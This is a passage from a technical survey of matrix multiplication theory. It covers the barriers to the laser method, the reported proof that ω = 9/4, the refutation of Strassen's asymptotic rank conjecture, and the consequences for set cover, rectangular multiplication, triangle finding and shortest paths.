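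Three of the 15 blocks are not matrix products. To include them, Coppersmith and Winograd defined the value of a tensor T, which measures how much matrix multiplication T contains. One takes N copies of T, extracts independent products ⟨n,m,p⟩, adds up (nmp)^τ for a fixed exponent τ, and takes the N-th root. The value is the largest result for any N. By Schönhage's inequality, the value at τ = ω/3 is at most the asymptotic rank of T. Coppersmith and Winograd estimated the values of the three blocks by applying the laser method to them. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2018) proved that their 1990 estimate was the best possible, which helps explain why nobody had improved it.

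Later researchers analysed the 4th, 8th, 16th and 32nd powers by computer. The best choice of q changed from 6 to 5, and the bound fell to 2.3729.

### Why higher powers stopped helping

Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, identified merging as the source of the gain and proved that it could yield little more. They defined a more general method that takes a high power of CW_q, keeps some of the blocks, and merges any that together form a matrix product. A single application covers the analysis of every power, including untried ways of grouping the blocks. For q = 5, the method cannot give a bound below 2.3078.

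The usual analysis squares the tensor repeatedly and fixes particular merges at each step. After four squarings, very little freedom remains. Ambainis and colleagues showed that analysing the 32nd or any higher power of CW_5 in this way cannot give a bound below 2.3725. Alman and Vassilevska Williams noted that the same limit applied to their refined laser method of 2020.

| q | Bound from CW_q itself | Bound from its 16th power | Limit of further squaring | Limit with free merging |
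|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.6312 | 2.6184 | 2.2387 |
| 5 | 2.3935 | 2.3729 | 2.3725 | 2.3078 |
| 6 | 2.3872 | 2.3737 | 2.3733 | 2.3234 |
| 8 | 2.3909 | 2.3838 | 2.3834 | 2.3508 |

The proof counts labels, and each surviving product must have its own label on each side, which limits how many products can survive. Merging relaxes this limit by a term proportional to ω − 2. If ω were 2, that term would be zero and merging would not help, so this method could have proved exponent 2 only if it could also have done so without merging.

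In 2023 Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou lowered the record to 2.371866, below the 2.3725 barrier. The barrier theorem still holds, because it applies only to analyses whose surviving blocks have different labels on all three sides. Duan, Wu and Zhou used a technique called asymmetric hashing, which lets blocks share a label on one side as long as they use different parts of the coordinates there. Later records used the same idea, and the last of them, 2.371177, was still far above 2.3078.

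### Irreversible starting tensors

The 2014 barriers left open whether a different analysis of CW_q could prove ω = 2. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* classified the possible analyses by the reductions they allow. The solar method, which includes the laser method and the group-theoretic approach, only sets coordinates to zero. The galactic method may also scale coordinates by powers of ε, and the universal method allows any degeneration. The paper showed that the galactic method cannot prove ω = 2 using any CW_q, but did not determine how close to 2 it can get. Slice rank, which was used in the 2016 results on groups, was not immediately applicable because the slice rank of the n-th power of CW_q can be much larger than 3ⁿ, even though that of CW_q is at most 3.

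Later in 2018 Alman found a way to bound the slice rank of high powers and obtained a limit for the universal method. Matthias Christandl, Péter Vrana and Jeroen Zuiddam independently reached the same numbers through Strassen's asymptotic spectrum. Their argument is short. Let T be a tensor with asymptotic rank R and asymptotic subrank Q, and suppose that m copies of T yield an n×n matrix product. This matrix product yields about n² independent multiplications, so n² ≤ Q^m. The bound on ω that one gets from T comes from the inequality n^ω ≤ R^m, so it equals m log R / log n. Since log n is at most (m/2) log Q, the bound is at least

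2 · log R / log Q.

If the copies of T yield several matrix products instead of one, the same limit holds.

Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam call log R / log Q the irreversibility of T. Making m copies of T takes roughly R^m multiplications, but the copies can be turned back into only about Q^m. A tensor is reversible if R = Q, and only a reversible tensor can be used to prove ω = 2.

The tensor CW_1 has R = 3 and Q ≈ 2.7551, which gives a limit of 2.16805. The number 2.7551 also appears in the cap-set bound, because CW_1 is the tensor for multiplying polynomials modulo t³, which is closely related to addition modulo 3. The limit rises with q, to 2.219 for CW_5, 2.244 for CW_7 and 2.255 for CW_8, so no method can get a bound below 2.16805 from a single CW_q.

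Alman also proved that if the laser method applies to a tensor and gives a bound above 2, no other method can get exponent 2 from that tensor. Coppersmith and Winograd's bound of 2.376 therefore implied that no method could prove ω = 2 using CW_6, although nobody knew this for 28 years.

The formula for cw_q, log_q(4R³/27), illustrates the theorem. It equals 2 exactly when R equals the asymptotic subrank of cw_q, which is 3(q/2)^(2/3). By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, this subrank is at most q + 1, with equality only for q = 2. Since R is never below q + 1, cw_2 was the only tensor of this family that could have been reversible. We now know that R is at least 3.178 for cw_2, while Q = 3, so cw_2 is not reversible and no method can get a bound below 2.105 from it.

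### The barriers compared with the true exponent

Each barrier applied only to algorithms that used a particular starting tensor or set of permitted steps. Other algorithms could still do better, so no barrier was a lower bound on ω. The proof that ω = 9/4 makes any barrier at or below 9/4 redundant, but barriers above 9/4 still show which methods cannot reach the true exponent.

| Proved | What the barrier limits | Lowest possible bound on ω | Compared with 9/4 |
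|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | repeated squaring of CW_5 | 2.3725 | above |
| 2014 | CW_5 with free merging | 2.3078 | above |
| 2014 | CW_1 with free merging | 2.2387 | below |
| 2018 | galactic method, any CW_q | an unspecified number above 2 | redundant |
| 2018 | any method, CW_q with q from 1 to 7 | 2.168 to 2.244, depending on q | below |
| 2018 | any method, CW_q with q ≥ 8 | at least 2.255 | above |
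| October 2026 | OpenAI's polynomial identities | 2.25 | equal |

A barrier above 9/4 still means that the method it limits could not have found the true exponent. For example, no analysis of CW_8 could have found it. A barrier below 9/4 now follows from the theorem that ω = 9/4, since no method can prove an upper bound below 9/4.

The values of q that had given the best records were a poor guide to the tensors' potential. According to Li, OpenAI's September bound of 2.258 came mainly from CW_1. Repeated squaring had given only 2.6312 for this tensor, and researchers had concentrated on CW_5 and CW_6. Yet CW_1 has the lowest irreversibility limit in the family, which made it the most promising by that measure.

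### How the October proof avoided them

Every matrix multiplication algorithm starts from independent scalar multiplications, which form a unit tensor, and unit tensors are reversible. The loss occurs at the intermediate tensor between the unit tensor and the matrix multiplication tensor. Laser-method proofs use powers of one fixed CW_q as the intermediate tensor, so they always lose at least a fixed amount. OpenAI's proof instead uses products of polynomials of length a and lets a grow.

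Amanov and colleagues summarise the proof as a chain of two reductions. Take 18 polynomial products with both lengths equal to a, three for each of the six ways of arranging the two inputs and the output. Interpolation computes all 18 nested together with (2a − 1)^18 multiplications. Asymptotically, they yield a product of matrices with sides of length a⁸. The resulting bound on ω is

18 log(2a − 1) / (8 log a),

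which tends to 18/8 = 9/4. It does so slowly, and is still 2.48 for a = 1,000.

The irreversibility of these polynomial products disappears as a grows. Their asymptotic rank is 2a − 1, and Strassen's scaling trick for matrix products shows that their asymptotic subrank is at least a. With the exponents 2i², 2j² and −k² on the three sides, where k = i + j, the total is (i − j)², so only the a independent multiplications with i = j survive. The barrier is therefore at most 2 log(2a − 1)/log a, which tends to 2 as a grows. So irreversibility doesn't explain why the proof stops at 9/4.

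### A step missing since 1986

Li argues that the main advance was a general fact about tensors that share a side, and that the polynomials were only a good application of it. The fact also improves the first application of the laser method. Strassen started from the tensor with outputs aᵢb₀, for i from 1 to q, and a₁b₁ + … + a_qb_q, which takes q + 1 multiplications. Its two blocks are ⟨q,1,1⟩ and ⟨1,q,1⟩, which share the inputs a₁, …, a_q.

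These inputs form a column in the first block and a row in the second. Coppersmith and Winograd called such indices "schizophrenic". In the 2N-th power, (2N choose N) blocks each multiply a q^N × q^N matrix by a vector. The blocks use the same left-hand inputs but arrange them into different matrices. If the arrangements were the same, the vectors could form the columns of one large right-hand matrix, which would give (2q)^ω ≤ (q + 1)³.

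Since they don't agree, Strassen combined the tensor with its cyclic permutations and extracted independent products, as he did when he computed the subrank of matrix multiplication. This gives 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³. In effect he replaced a factor of 2^ω with 2², which is smaller unless ω = 2.

| Inequality | Best q | Bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 4q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³ | 5 | 2.479 |
| 2^ω q^ω ≤ (q + 1)³ | 3 | 2.321 |

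The untwisting lemma, as Li calls it, applies to r tensors T₁, …, T_r that share one side and become identical after suitable changes of coordinates, which may differ between tensors even on the shared side. Asymptotically, these tensors are as useful as r copies of one tensor with a truly common side.

The proof is a laser-method argument. It combines the bundle of tensors with the multiplication of polynomials in t, ignoring all powers from t^(2r) on. This produces a copy of each Tᵢ for every pair of powers j and k with j + k < 2r. With cᵢ = r + i − 1, the proof then scales the coordinates to multiply each copy by ε^((j + k − cᵢ)²). The shared side's part of this exponent depends only on j + k, so the same scaling works for all the tensors. As ε goes to 0, only the copies with j + k = cᵢ remain. Because the numbers cᵢ are all different, the tensors no longer share anything. The r + i remaining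 copies of each Tᵢ together form an inner product of at least r terms.

The truncated polynomial product takes 2r multiplications, so this gives the separation step in OpenAI's proof. The lost factor of 2 disappears in high powers.

Li had conjectured the lemma in the spring of 2026 and checked it against the known spectral points, but could not prove it. The bound of 2.321 is lower than every laser-method record between 1990 and 2026, although researchers had known throughout that period about Strassen's tensor and how to compute it with q + 1 multiplications. The long stall near 2.37 was therefore due less to the starting tensors than to how researchers handled shared sides.

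The 2014 barriers and those for the solar and galactic methods do not apply to the proof, because it brings in an auxiliary tensor and cancels that tensor at the end. The proof is still a universal method, so even with the untwisting lemma, CW_q cannot give a bound below 2.16805.

### The proof in terms of value

Doğan and colleagues state the same fact using a modified version of Coppersmith and Winograd's value. Their version, V, lets one borrow extra matrix products at the start and divide out their contribution at the end, and it averages over the six arrangements of a tensor's sides. They prove that V^(1/τ) behaves like the rescaled spectral points in OpenAI's proof. For tensors that share a side, V^(1/τ) of the tensors together is at least the sum of V^(1/τ) for each one.

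A matrix product ⟨n,m,p⟩ contributes nmp to such a sum. Each block of Strassen's tensor contributes q, so V is at least (2q)^τ and at most the asymptotic rank, q + 1. Setting τ = ω/3 gives the bound of 2.321.

The inequality also shows why OpenAI needed long polynomials. Amanov and colleagues work out the case of multiplying polynomials of lengths 2 and 4, which takes five multiplications. This product degenerates to ⟨2,1,2⟩ and ⟨1,2,1⟩ with a shared side, which contribute 4 + 2 = 6. The inequality is then 6^(ω/3) ≤ 5, so ω is at most 2.695. Strassen's 1986 tensor with q = 3 also contributes 6 but takes only four multiplications. Short polynomials are therefore a worse starting point than Strassen's tensor, and polynomials become a better one only as their length increases.

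Li uses a similar value with borrowed matrix products, and shows that borrowing is unnecessary for polynomials of length 7 or more. High powers of the polynomial product of length a contain matrix products ⟨n,m,p⟩ whose volume nmp is about a^(4/3) per copy. These proofs need neither spectral points nor duality, so they show more directly what the polynomials are converted into.

### The operational barrier

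On 22 October, when 9/4 was only an upper bound, Amanov and colleagues asked whether a better combination of OpenAI's ingredients could lower it. They treated the ingredients (interpolation, separation, tripling and concavity) as formal rules and looked for a function that satisfies all of them and assigns n^(9/4) to an n×n matrix product and r to r independent multiplications. If such a function exists, any derivation using these rules that computes the matrix product with r multiplications must have r ≥ n^(9/4).

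They found one. It gives the product of polynomials of lengths a ≤ b the value F(a,b)^(3/4), where

F(a,b) = ((3a − 1)/2)^(1/3) · (a + 2b − 1)/2.

For a = 1, F(1,b) = b, as expected for a number times a row. For a fixed a, F grows linearly in b, so the concavity inequality holds with equality when b > a. Replacing b by 3b + a − 1 multiplies F by exactly 3, so tripling also loses nothing. Only interpolation does, because it uses 2a − 1 multiplications for a product with the value (3a − 1)/2, but it loses at most a constant factor, which does not affect the exponent.

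The theorem is called an operational barrier because it limits a list of operations rather than a starting tensor. Adding another reduction between tensors to the list could lead to a bound below 9/4 only if that reduction violated one of the function's inequalities. Amanov and colleagues did not know whether the function agreed with a spectral point on polynomial and matrix products, and noted that ω would be 9/4 if it did.

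In October this was weak evidence that 9/4 was the true exponent, because the 2014 barriers had also described the limits of the best methods of their time, and ω turned out to be lower than those limits. A month later, OpenAI's lower bound supplied a spectral point that agrees with the function on every matrix product. It does not settle whether the two also agree on polynomial products. But a new ingredient that fails the test can no longer lower the bound, because no valid reduction leads below 9/4.

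## The asymptotic rank conjecture falls with it

In 1994 Strassen conjectured a general law that would have given matrix multiplication exponent 2 as a special case. His asymptotic rank conjecture says that the asymptotic rank, the rank per copy of very many copies, equals n for every n×n×n tensor that is

- concise, meaning that all three flattening ranks equal n, so no change of coordinates makes any coordinate superfluous, and
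- tight, meaning that in suitable coordinates one can number the coordinates on each side with distinct integers so that the three numbers of every nonzero entry add up to zero.

Since each flattening rank is a spectral point, the asymptotic rank of a concise tensor is at least n. The conjecture is that the asymptotic rank always equals this lower bound. The textbook *Algebraic Complexity Theory* (1997), by Peter Bürgisser, Michael Clausen and Amin Shokrollahi, asks whether the same holds without assuming that the tensor is tight. The claim that it does is called the extended asymptotic rank conjecture.

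The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ of 2×2 matrix multiplication is a concise 4×4×4 array. To show that it is tight, we let the indices be 0 and 1, and number aᵢⱼ by i + 2j, bⱼₖ by 4k − 2j, and the output in position (i, k) by −i − 4k. The four numbers for each matrix are distinct, and the three numbers for each term aᵢⱼbⱼₖ add up to zero. The asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is 2^ω. The conjecture would make this 4, so ω would be 2. As Zhou notes, ω = 9/4 refutes both forms of the conjecture, because the asymptotic rank is then 2^(9/4), or about 4.757.

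The 3×3×3 tensor cw_2 is a smaller counterexample, with asymptotic rank at least 3.178. No 2×2×2 tensor is a counterexample, because two multiplications are enough to approximate any of them.

There was never much direct evidence for the conjecture. Pratt (2023), in *A stronger connection between the asymptotic rank conjecture and the set cover conjecture*, remarked that he knew of no tensor whose border rank exceeds n but whose asymptotic rank is n. In other words, no known example showed the full predicted saving appearing only when many copies of a tensor were taken together. The support functionals and quantum functionals, the main spectral points known at the time, never give an n×n×n tensor a value above n. But Kaski and Michałek (2024), in *A Universal Sequence of Tensors for the Asymptotic Rank Conjecture*, warned that these functionals were far from giving tight lower bounds in general.

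Pratt also pointed out that refuting the conjecture would yield explicit tensors of high rank, which complexity theorists had long tried to find. The matrix multiplication tensor is now known to be one, since its rank as an N×N×N array is at least N^(9/8).

### How large the asymptotic rank can be

Let σ be the smallest number such that, for every n, every n×n×n tensor has asymptotic rank at most n^σ. The extended conjecture is that σ = 1. Matrix multiplication implies that σ is at least 9/8. By Zhou's results, no matrix product, square or rectangular, gives a larger exponent relative to its longest side, but other tensors do.

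Strassen found an upper bound for σ in 1988. Connect side 1 of a tensor to side 2 and to side 3 by two wires, each carrying an index with n values. Side 1 then has n² coordinates, one for each pair of coordinates on the other two sides, so a linear map on side 1 can produce any n×n×n tensor T. Every spectral point φ therefore satisfies φ(T) ≤ n^(P₁₂ + P₃₁), where P₁₂ and P₃₁ are the prices of a shared bit. The same argument works with side 2 or side 3 as the hub. Multiplying the three inequalities and taking the cube root gives

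φ(T) ≤ n^(2(P₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁)/3) ≤ n^(2ω/3).

With ω = 9/4, σ is at most 3/2. In May 2026, *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* lowered Strassen's bound very slightly for each n.

OpenAI's November manuscripts treat the three sides of a tensor as points and P₁₂, P₂₃ and P₃₁ as the distances between them. The hub can be any point z, not just one of those three, and three bundles of wires from z to them are enough to produce any n×n×n tensor. The best hub is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the three.

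Zhou proved that this estimate can't be improved for a given spectral point. By OpenAI's extension theorem, linear maps at the hub can produce tensors whose value per copy comes arbitrarily close to the limit set by the median. Each triangle therefore gives a lower bound on σ.

The equilateral triangle and the tripod give different bounds. In the table, the unit of length is the length needed for one bit that all three sides share.

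| | Tripod | Euclidean equilateral triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two corners | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Sum of the three distances | 9/4 | 2 |
| Distance from a corner to the median | 3/8 | 2/(3√3) ≈ 0.385 |
| Exponent for square matrix products | 9/8 | 1 |
| Highest exponent for any tensor | 9/8 | 2/√3 ≈ 1.155 |

A square matrix product uses wires along the edges of the triangle. Each edge has half as many wires as a general tensor of the same size may need from the hub at the centre to each corner, so the exponent of the matrix product is half the sum of the three distances between corners. In the tripod, the paths between the tips all pass through the centre, so wiring along the edges has the same total length as wiring through the centre. In the Euclidean triangle, wiring through the centre is longer. The Euclidean triangle therefore gives the better lower bound for tensors in general,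 although it gives nothing new for matrix multiplication.

Curvature also improves the upper bound. In a space of nonpositive curvature, three points have a hub at least as good as the one in the Euclidean triangle with the same sides. The shortest network in a Euclidean triangle is at most the perimeter divided by √3. The perimeter here is at most 9/4, so σ is at most 9/(4√3), about 1.299. Josh Alman, Mateusz Michałek and Virginia Vassilevska Williams lowered this to 10161/8503, just under 1.195, in a preprint of 26 November 2026. In the same preprint, they also found the lower bound 2/√3 independently of Zhou.

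The value of σ therefore lies between 1.155 and 1.195. Kaski and Michałek had constructed an explicit sequence of tensors whose exponents determine this worst-case value. For 3×3×3 tensors, the new upper bound gives an asymptotic rank of at most 3.72. In May, the best bound for just one of these tensors, cw_2, was 3.931.

Strassen was right that taking many copies of a tensor saves many multiplications. For most n×n×n tensors, a single copy needs on the order of n² multiplications, while many copies together need at most n^1.195 each. He was wrong only in conjecturing that the number per copy always falls to n.

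The asymptotic rank conjecture would also have settled a question about which numbers can be asymptotic ranks. Christandl, Hoeberechts and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Tensor Rank Is Characterized by Polynomials*, showed that asymptotic ranks can't approach a limit from above without eventually reaching it. They left open whether the same is true from below. The conjecture would have implied that it is, because every asymptotic rank would be a whole number. That argument fails because 2^(9/4) is an asymptotic rank and not a whole number, but its conclusion may still be true.

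### Even and odd numbers of sides

The extended conjecture has a natural analogue for tensors with k > 3 sides and n coordinates on each side. It says that none of them has a larger asymptotic rank than a tensor whose sides are paired, with each pair sharing an index with n values. If k is even, flattening the paired tensor, with one side from each pair in the rows and the other in the columns, gives a matrix of rank n^(k/2). If k is odd, one side is left over and the rank is n^((k−1)/2).

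Zhou proved that this is true for every even k and false for every odd k ≥ 3. The even case follows from the hub argument. His inequality for the Pᵢⱼ holds for any number of sides and, with equal weights, bounds their sum over all pairs by k²/4. Using side j as the hub bounds the asymptotic rank of a general tensor by n^(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the sum of Pᵢⱼ over all other sides i. Adding up sⱼ over all k possible hubs counts each pair twice, so the total is at most k²/2 and the average is at most k/2. Some hub therefore has sⱼ ≤ k/2, so the asymptotic rank is at most n^(k/2). Kirill Khoruzhii proved this bound first, in October.

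For k = 3 the same argument gives only Strassen's exponent of 3/2.

| Sides | Exponent predicted by the analogue | Largest exponent with indices shared by pairs of sides | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.155 to 1.195 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.042 | at least 2.066 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.025 | at least 3.043 |

The entry 2.042 is 49/24. This is half of Anand's 49/12 for the five-cycle tensor, because each side of that tensor has n² coordinates. The excess at odd orders shrinks towards zero as the number of sides grows.

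When a tensor has more than three sides, its rank no longer measures how much computation the problem takes. For example, computing (x·y)(u·v) for vectors of length n takes 2n + 1 multiplications, but the corresponding tensor with four sides has rank n², because in a rank decomposition one can't compute x·y first and then reuse the result. Zhou proved that rank and the amount of computation agree asymptotically for concise tensors with three sides, so the failure of the conjecture does limit algorithms for those tensors.

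### Set cover

The conjecture had become an assumption in the study of exponential-time algorithms. The set cover problem is to decide, given a family of subsets of n elements and a number t, whether some t of the subsets together contain all the elements. Dynamic programming over all subsets of the n elements takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the set cover conjecture, the base 2 can't be lowered even if all the given sets are small: for every ε > 0 there is a size s such that no algorithm solves the problem for sets of at most s elements in time (2 − ε)ⁿ.

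Björklund and Kaski (2023), in *The Asymptotic Rank Conjecture and the Set Cover Conjecture Are Not Both True*, connected the two conjectures through the W tensor, a 2×2×2 array with three ones. After relabelling, these ones correspond to the three ways of giving one element to one of three sets, so the ones in the tensor's n-th power correspond to the ways of dividing n elements among three sets. A covering by small sets can be trimmed to a partition and its parts gathered into three groups, so a fast test for three-way partitions gives a fast algorithm for set cover.

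The asymptotic rank of W is exactly 2, so using its powers directly takes 2ⁿ steps. Björklund and Kaski instead start from the third power, an 8×8×8 array with 27 ones, and delete three of the ones. The remaining 24 form a concise and tight 7×7×7 tensor Q. Under the asymptotic rank conjecture, Q would have asymptotic rank 7, compared with 8 for the third power of W. The deletions cause the algorithm to miss some partitions, so it shuffles the elements and tries again. These repeats raise the running time per group of three elements by a factor of 27/24, from 7 to 7.875, which is still below 8. Björklund and Kaski use Q on only a small part of the input and get a running time of about 1.99999ⁿ.

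Pratt obtained 1.89ⁿ from the same assumption with more symmetric tensors. The sides of his tensor T_k are indexed by the k-element subsets of a 3k-element set, and an entry is 1 if the three subsets form a partition. Over the complex numbers, T₁ is cw_2 in other coordinates. The algorithm shuffles the elements, cuts them into blocks of 3k, and looks for partitions that divide every block equally. For large k, each side of T_k has about 6.75ᵏ coordinates, and the cube root of 6.75 is 1.89. But the method beats 2ⁿ only when k is at least 11, and T₁₁ has more than 190 million coordinates on each side.

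Both theorems are still true, but they no longer imply anything about set cover, because they assume the asymptotic rank conjecture, which is false. That conjecture and the set cover conjecture can't both be true, but refuting the first doesn't prove the second.

However, the proofs need much less than the full conjecture. Björklund and Kaski's algorithm works if the asymptotic rank of Q is below 8 · 24/27, or about 7.11. Pratt's method beats 2ⁿ if the asymptotic rank of T_k grows more slowly than 8ᵏ. The known bound is 8ᵏ/2, and a bound below 2 · 8ᵏ/(9k) for a single k would refute the set cover conjecture. The asymptotic rank conjecture could still hold for these tensors even if it fails for matrix products.

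The algorithms need exponents below 1.008 for Q and 1.089 for T_k, but the worst-case exponent σ is at least 1.155, so no bound that holds for all tensors can be low enough. Justifying the algorithms would require studying the partition tensors themselves.

The refutation removes one reason to doubt the set cover conjecture. Pratt had shown that the conjecture implies that some tensors have an exponent above 1.08, which seemed unlikely while people expected every exponent to be 1. Matrix multiplication has exponent 1.125, so such tensors do exist.

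### Chromatic number and other problems

Several other algorithms depended on the same partition tensors. The chromatic number of a graph is the least number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that neighbours differ. The best general algorithm for computing it, from 2009, takes about 2ⁿ steps for n vertices. *Fast Deterministic Chromatic Number under the Asymptotic Rank Conjecture*, by Björklund, Kaski, Pratt and two colleagues, lowered this to 1.99982ⁿ under the conjecture. Björklund and Kaski had also derived an algorithm faster than 2ⁿ to decide whether a directed graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every vertex once. *Faster algorithms for k-Orthogonal Vectors in low dimension* (2025) extended the result for set cover to families with sets of any size.

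None of these conclusions has a proof any more, but none has been refuted. *Asymptotic Rank Speedup Theorems, Revisited* points out that better bounds for certain tensors would be enough for set cover, and that similar connections exist for the chromatic number and the permanent. By contrast, ω = 2 required ⟨2,2,2⟩ itself to have the minimum possible asymptotic rank, so it was refuted along with the conjecture.

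### Whether the set cover conjecture still stands

The set cover conjecture was open in August 2026. Alman, Li and Pratt (2026), in *An algorithm for k-set cover*, gave the fastest unconditional algorithm, which takes 2^((1 − 1/s + O(1/s^(3/2)))n) steps for sets of at most s elements. The saving in the exponent disappears as s grows, so the algorithm doesn't contradict the conjecture. They also recalled that, if the conjecture is true, the known algorithms for subset sum, Steiner tree and several other problems are essentially optimal.

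Two months later, the most closely related conjecture, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), was also refuted. It makes the same kind of claim about k-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses contain at most k literals: the base of the running time approaches 2 as k grows. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that solve k-SAT in 2^(o(n)) steps for every fixed k. These algorithms also refute the weaker exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT.

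They don't refute the set cover conjecture. Researchers had suspected that SETH implies it but never proved this, and even a proof would not support the conjecture now that SETH is false. But the conjecture has lost its best analogy, which was SETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis is still plausible: no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. That hypothesis can't replace SETH here because it is too coarse to distinguish 2ⁿ from 1.89ⁿ.

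*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (November 2026) still assumes the set cover conjecture for one of its lower bounds, so researchers were treating the conjecture as open after both hypotheses about satisfiability had been refuted.

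## Rectangular matrices and running times that depend on ω

Many algorithms that use fast matrix multiplication multiply rectangular matrices rather than square ones. Let ω(k) be the exponent for multiplying an n×n^k matrix by an n^k×n matrix, so that ω(1) is ω. Its exact value is

- 2 for k ≤ 1/2,
- 1 + k + 1/(4k) for k ≥ 1/2.

Uznański (2026) proved the upper bound for fields of characteristic zero in *Rectangular matrix multiplication from polynomial products*, within days of OpenAI's October release. He credits the proofs and the text entirely to OpenAI's Codex. Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every field. Virginia Vassilevska Williams then proved the bound tight in a November manuscript, *The exponents for rectangular matrix multiplication are also tight*. According to Zhou, her proof follows the same geometric approach as OpenAI's lower bound for square matrices.

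| k | Exponent if ω were 2 | True exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2.017 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.113 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.667 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.125 |

The middle column gives the smallest possible exponent, because an algorithm must read the inputs and write down the output. The gap above this minimum is largest for square matrices, where it is 1/4. For k above 1 the gap is 1/(4k), which shrinks as the inner dimension grows.

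The excess is zero at k = 1/2, as when a matrix with a million rows and a thousand columns multiplies one with a thousand rows and a million columns. Each entry of the output is a sum of √n terms, so the textbook method takes n^2.5 multiplications. The best algorithms take n^(2+ε) for any ε > 0, so the number of multiplications per entry grows more slowly than any positive power of n.

The largest k with ω(k) = 2 is called the dual exponent, α. Le Gall's *Faster Algorithms for Rectangular Matrix Multiplication* (2012) states that ω = 2 exactly when α = 1, so raising α was one possible strategy for proving that ω = 2. If ω(k) = 2 for some k just below 1, cutting a square product into n^(1−k) thin ones gives ω ≤ 3 − k. Anyone who believed that ω = 2 therefore expected α to be 1. Coppersmith showed in 1982 that α is above 0.172, and by 2024 the lower bound had reached 0.321334. OpenAI's September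 manuscript raised it to 0.465 over the complex numbers, and Uznański raised it to 1/2, which is the exact value.

### Why the threshold is one half

By duality, ω(k) is the largest value of P₃₁ + kP₁₂ + P₂₃ over all spectral points, where P₁₂, P₂₃ and P₃₁ are the prices of a bit shared by two sides. With the weights √k, √k and 1/√k on sides 1, 2 and 3, Zhou's inequality for these prices becomes

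4(kP₁₂ + P₂₃ + P₃₁) ≤ (2√k + 1/√k)² = 4k + 4 + 1/k,

and dividing by 4 gives 1 + k + 1/(4k). This expression is smallest at k = 1/2, where it equals 2. For smaller k it rises again, but a thinner product is part of a thicker one, so the exponent stays at 2.

Zhou's description of the possible prices also shows when the bound is attained. The prices of a spectral point correspond to three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃, and the inequality above is an equality exactly when ku₁ + ku₂ + u₃ = 0. Arrows of lengths k, k and 1 must therefore close up into a triangle, which is possible only if 2k ≥ 1. When they do, the prices are

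P₁₂ = 1 − 1/(4k²) and P₂₃ = P₃₁ = 1/2 + 1/(4k).

For k = 1, all three values are 3/4, as in the tripod. For k = 1/2, they are 0, 1 and 1, the same as for the flattening rank for the output, so the lower bound there is just the size of the output.

Uznański used OpenAI's polynomial identities to derive the upper bound in a different form. If we write each exponent as the squared cosine of an angle between 0° and 90°, the three angles add up to at least 90°. For square matrices, the best choice is 30° for all three angles, which makes each exponent cos² 30° = 3/4.

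The same argument covers products whose three dimensions are n^a, n^b and n^c in any order. For a ≥ b ≥ c, the exponent is a + b if 1/c ≥ 1/a + 1/b, and (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc) otherwise. The value a + b is the least possible.

### Finding triangles

Papers on algorithms often give a running time in terms of ω and add what it would be if ω were 2. Now that ω is known to be 9/4, the exponents in the general bounds can be evaluated, and the bounds that assume ω = 2 are obsolete.

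A standard example is deciding whether a graph with m edges contains a triangle, three vertices that are all joined to each other. If A is the matrix with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, the (i, j) entry of A² counts the common neighbours of i and j. We can therefore detect a triangle by computing A² and checking whether the entry for any edge is nonzero. For n vertices this takes about n^ω steps, which is more than necessary if the graph has few edges.

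Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick treated vertices with few neighbours separately in 1997. Fix a limit D:

- If a triangle contains a vertex with at most D neighbours, one can find it by taking each edge at such a vertex and trying all of the vertex's other neighbours. This takes about mD steps.
- Otherwise all three vertices have more than D neighbours. There are at most 2m/D such vertices, so a matrix product finds the triangle in about (m/D)^ω steps.

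The two costs are equal when D = m^((ω−1)/(ω+1)), and the total is then m^(2ω/(ω+1)). For ω = 9/4 this is

2 · (9/4) / (13/4) = 18/13,

so the algorithm takes about m^1.385 steps. The limit D is m^(5/13), and the matrices have about m^(8/13) rows. If ω were 2, the exponent would be 4/3. With the record of August 2026 it was 1.407, so the October upper bound brought the algorithm about a third of the way from there to 4/3, and the lower bound rules out the rest.

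### Shortest paths

Zwick's algorithm of 2002 finds the distance between every two vertices of a directed graph whose edges all have length 1. Its running time is the same as it would be if ω were 2.

The algorithm handles short and long paths separately. For paths with about n^(1−r) edges, a set of roughly n^r vertices is enough to include a suitable intermediate vertex on a shortest path for every pair that needs one. For each pair i and j, the algorithm minimises the distance from i to v plus the distance from v to j over all v in the set. This resembles the product of an n×n^r matrix and an n^r×n matrix, with addition in place of multiplication and the minimum in place of the sum.

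There are two ways to compute it:

- One can try every v for every pair, in n^(2+r) steps.
- One can replace a distance d by the power x^d. Multiplying powers adds the distances, and the lowest power in each output entry gives the minimum. The entries are now polynomials of degree about n^(1−r), so the cost is n^(1−r) times that of an ordinary matrix product, or n^(1−r+ω(r)).

The first method is better for long paths and the second for short ones. They cost the same when ω(r) = 1 + 2r. Since ω(1/2) = 2, this happens at r = 1/2, and both then take n^2.5 steps. For shorter paths, r is above 1/2 and the second method's exponent is

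1 − r + (1 + r + 1/(4r)) = 2 + 1/(4r),

which falls to 2.25 at r = 1. Paths with about √n edges are therefore the most expensive.

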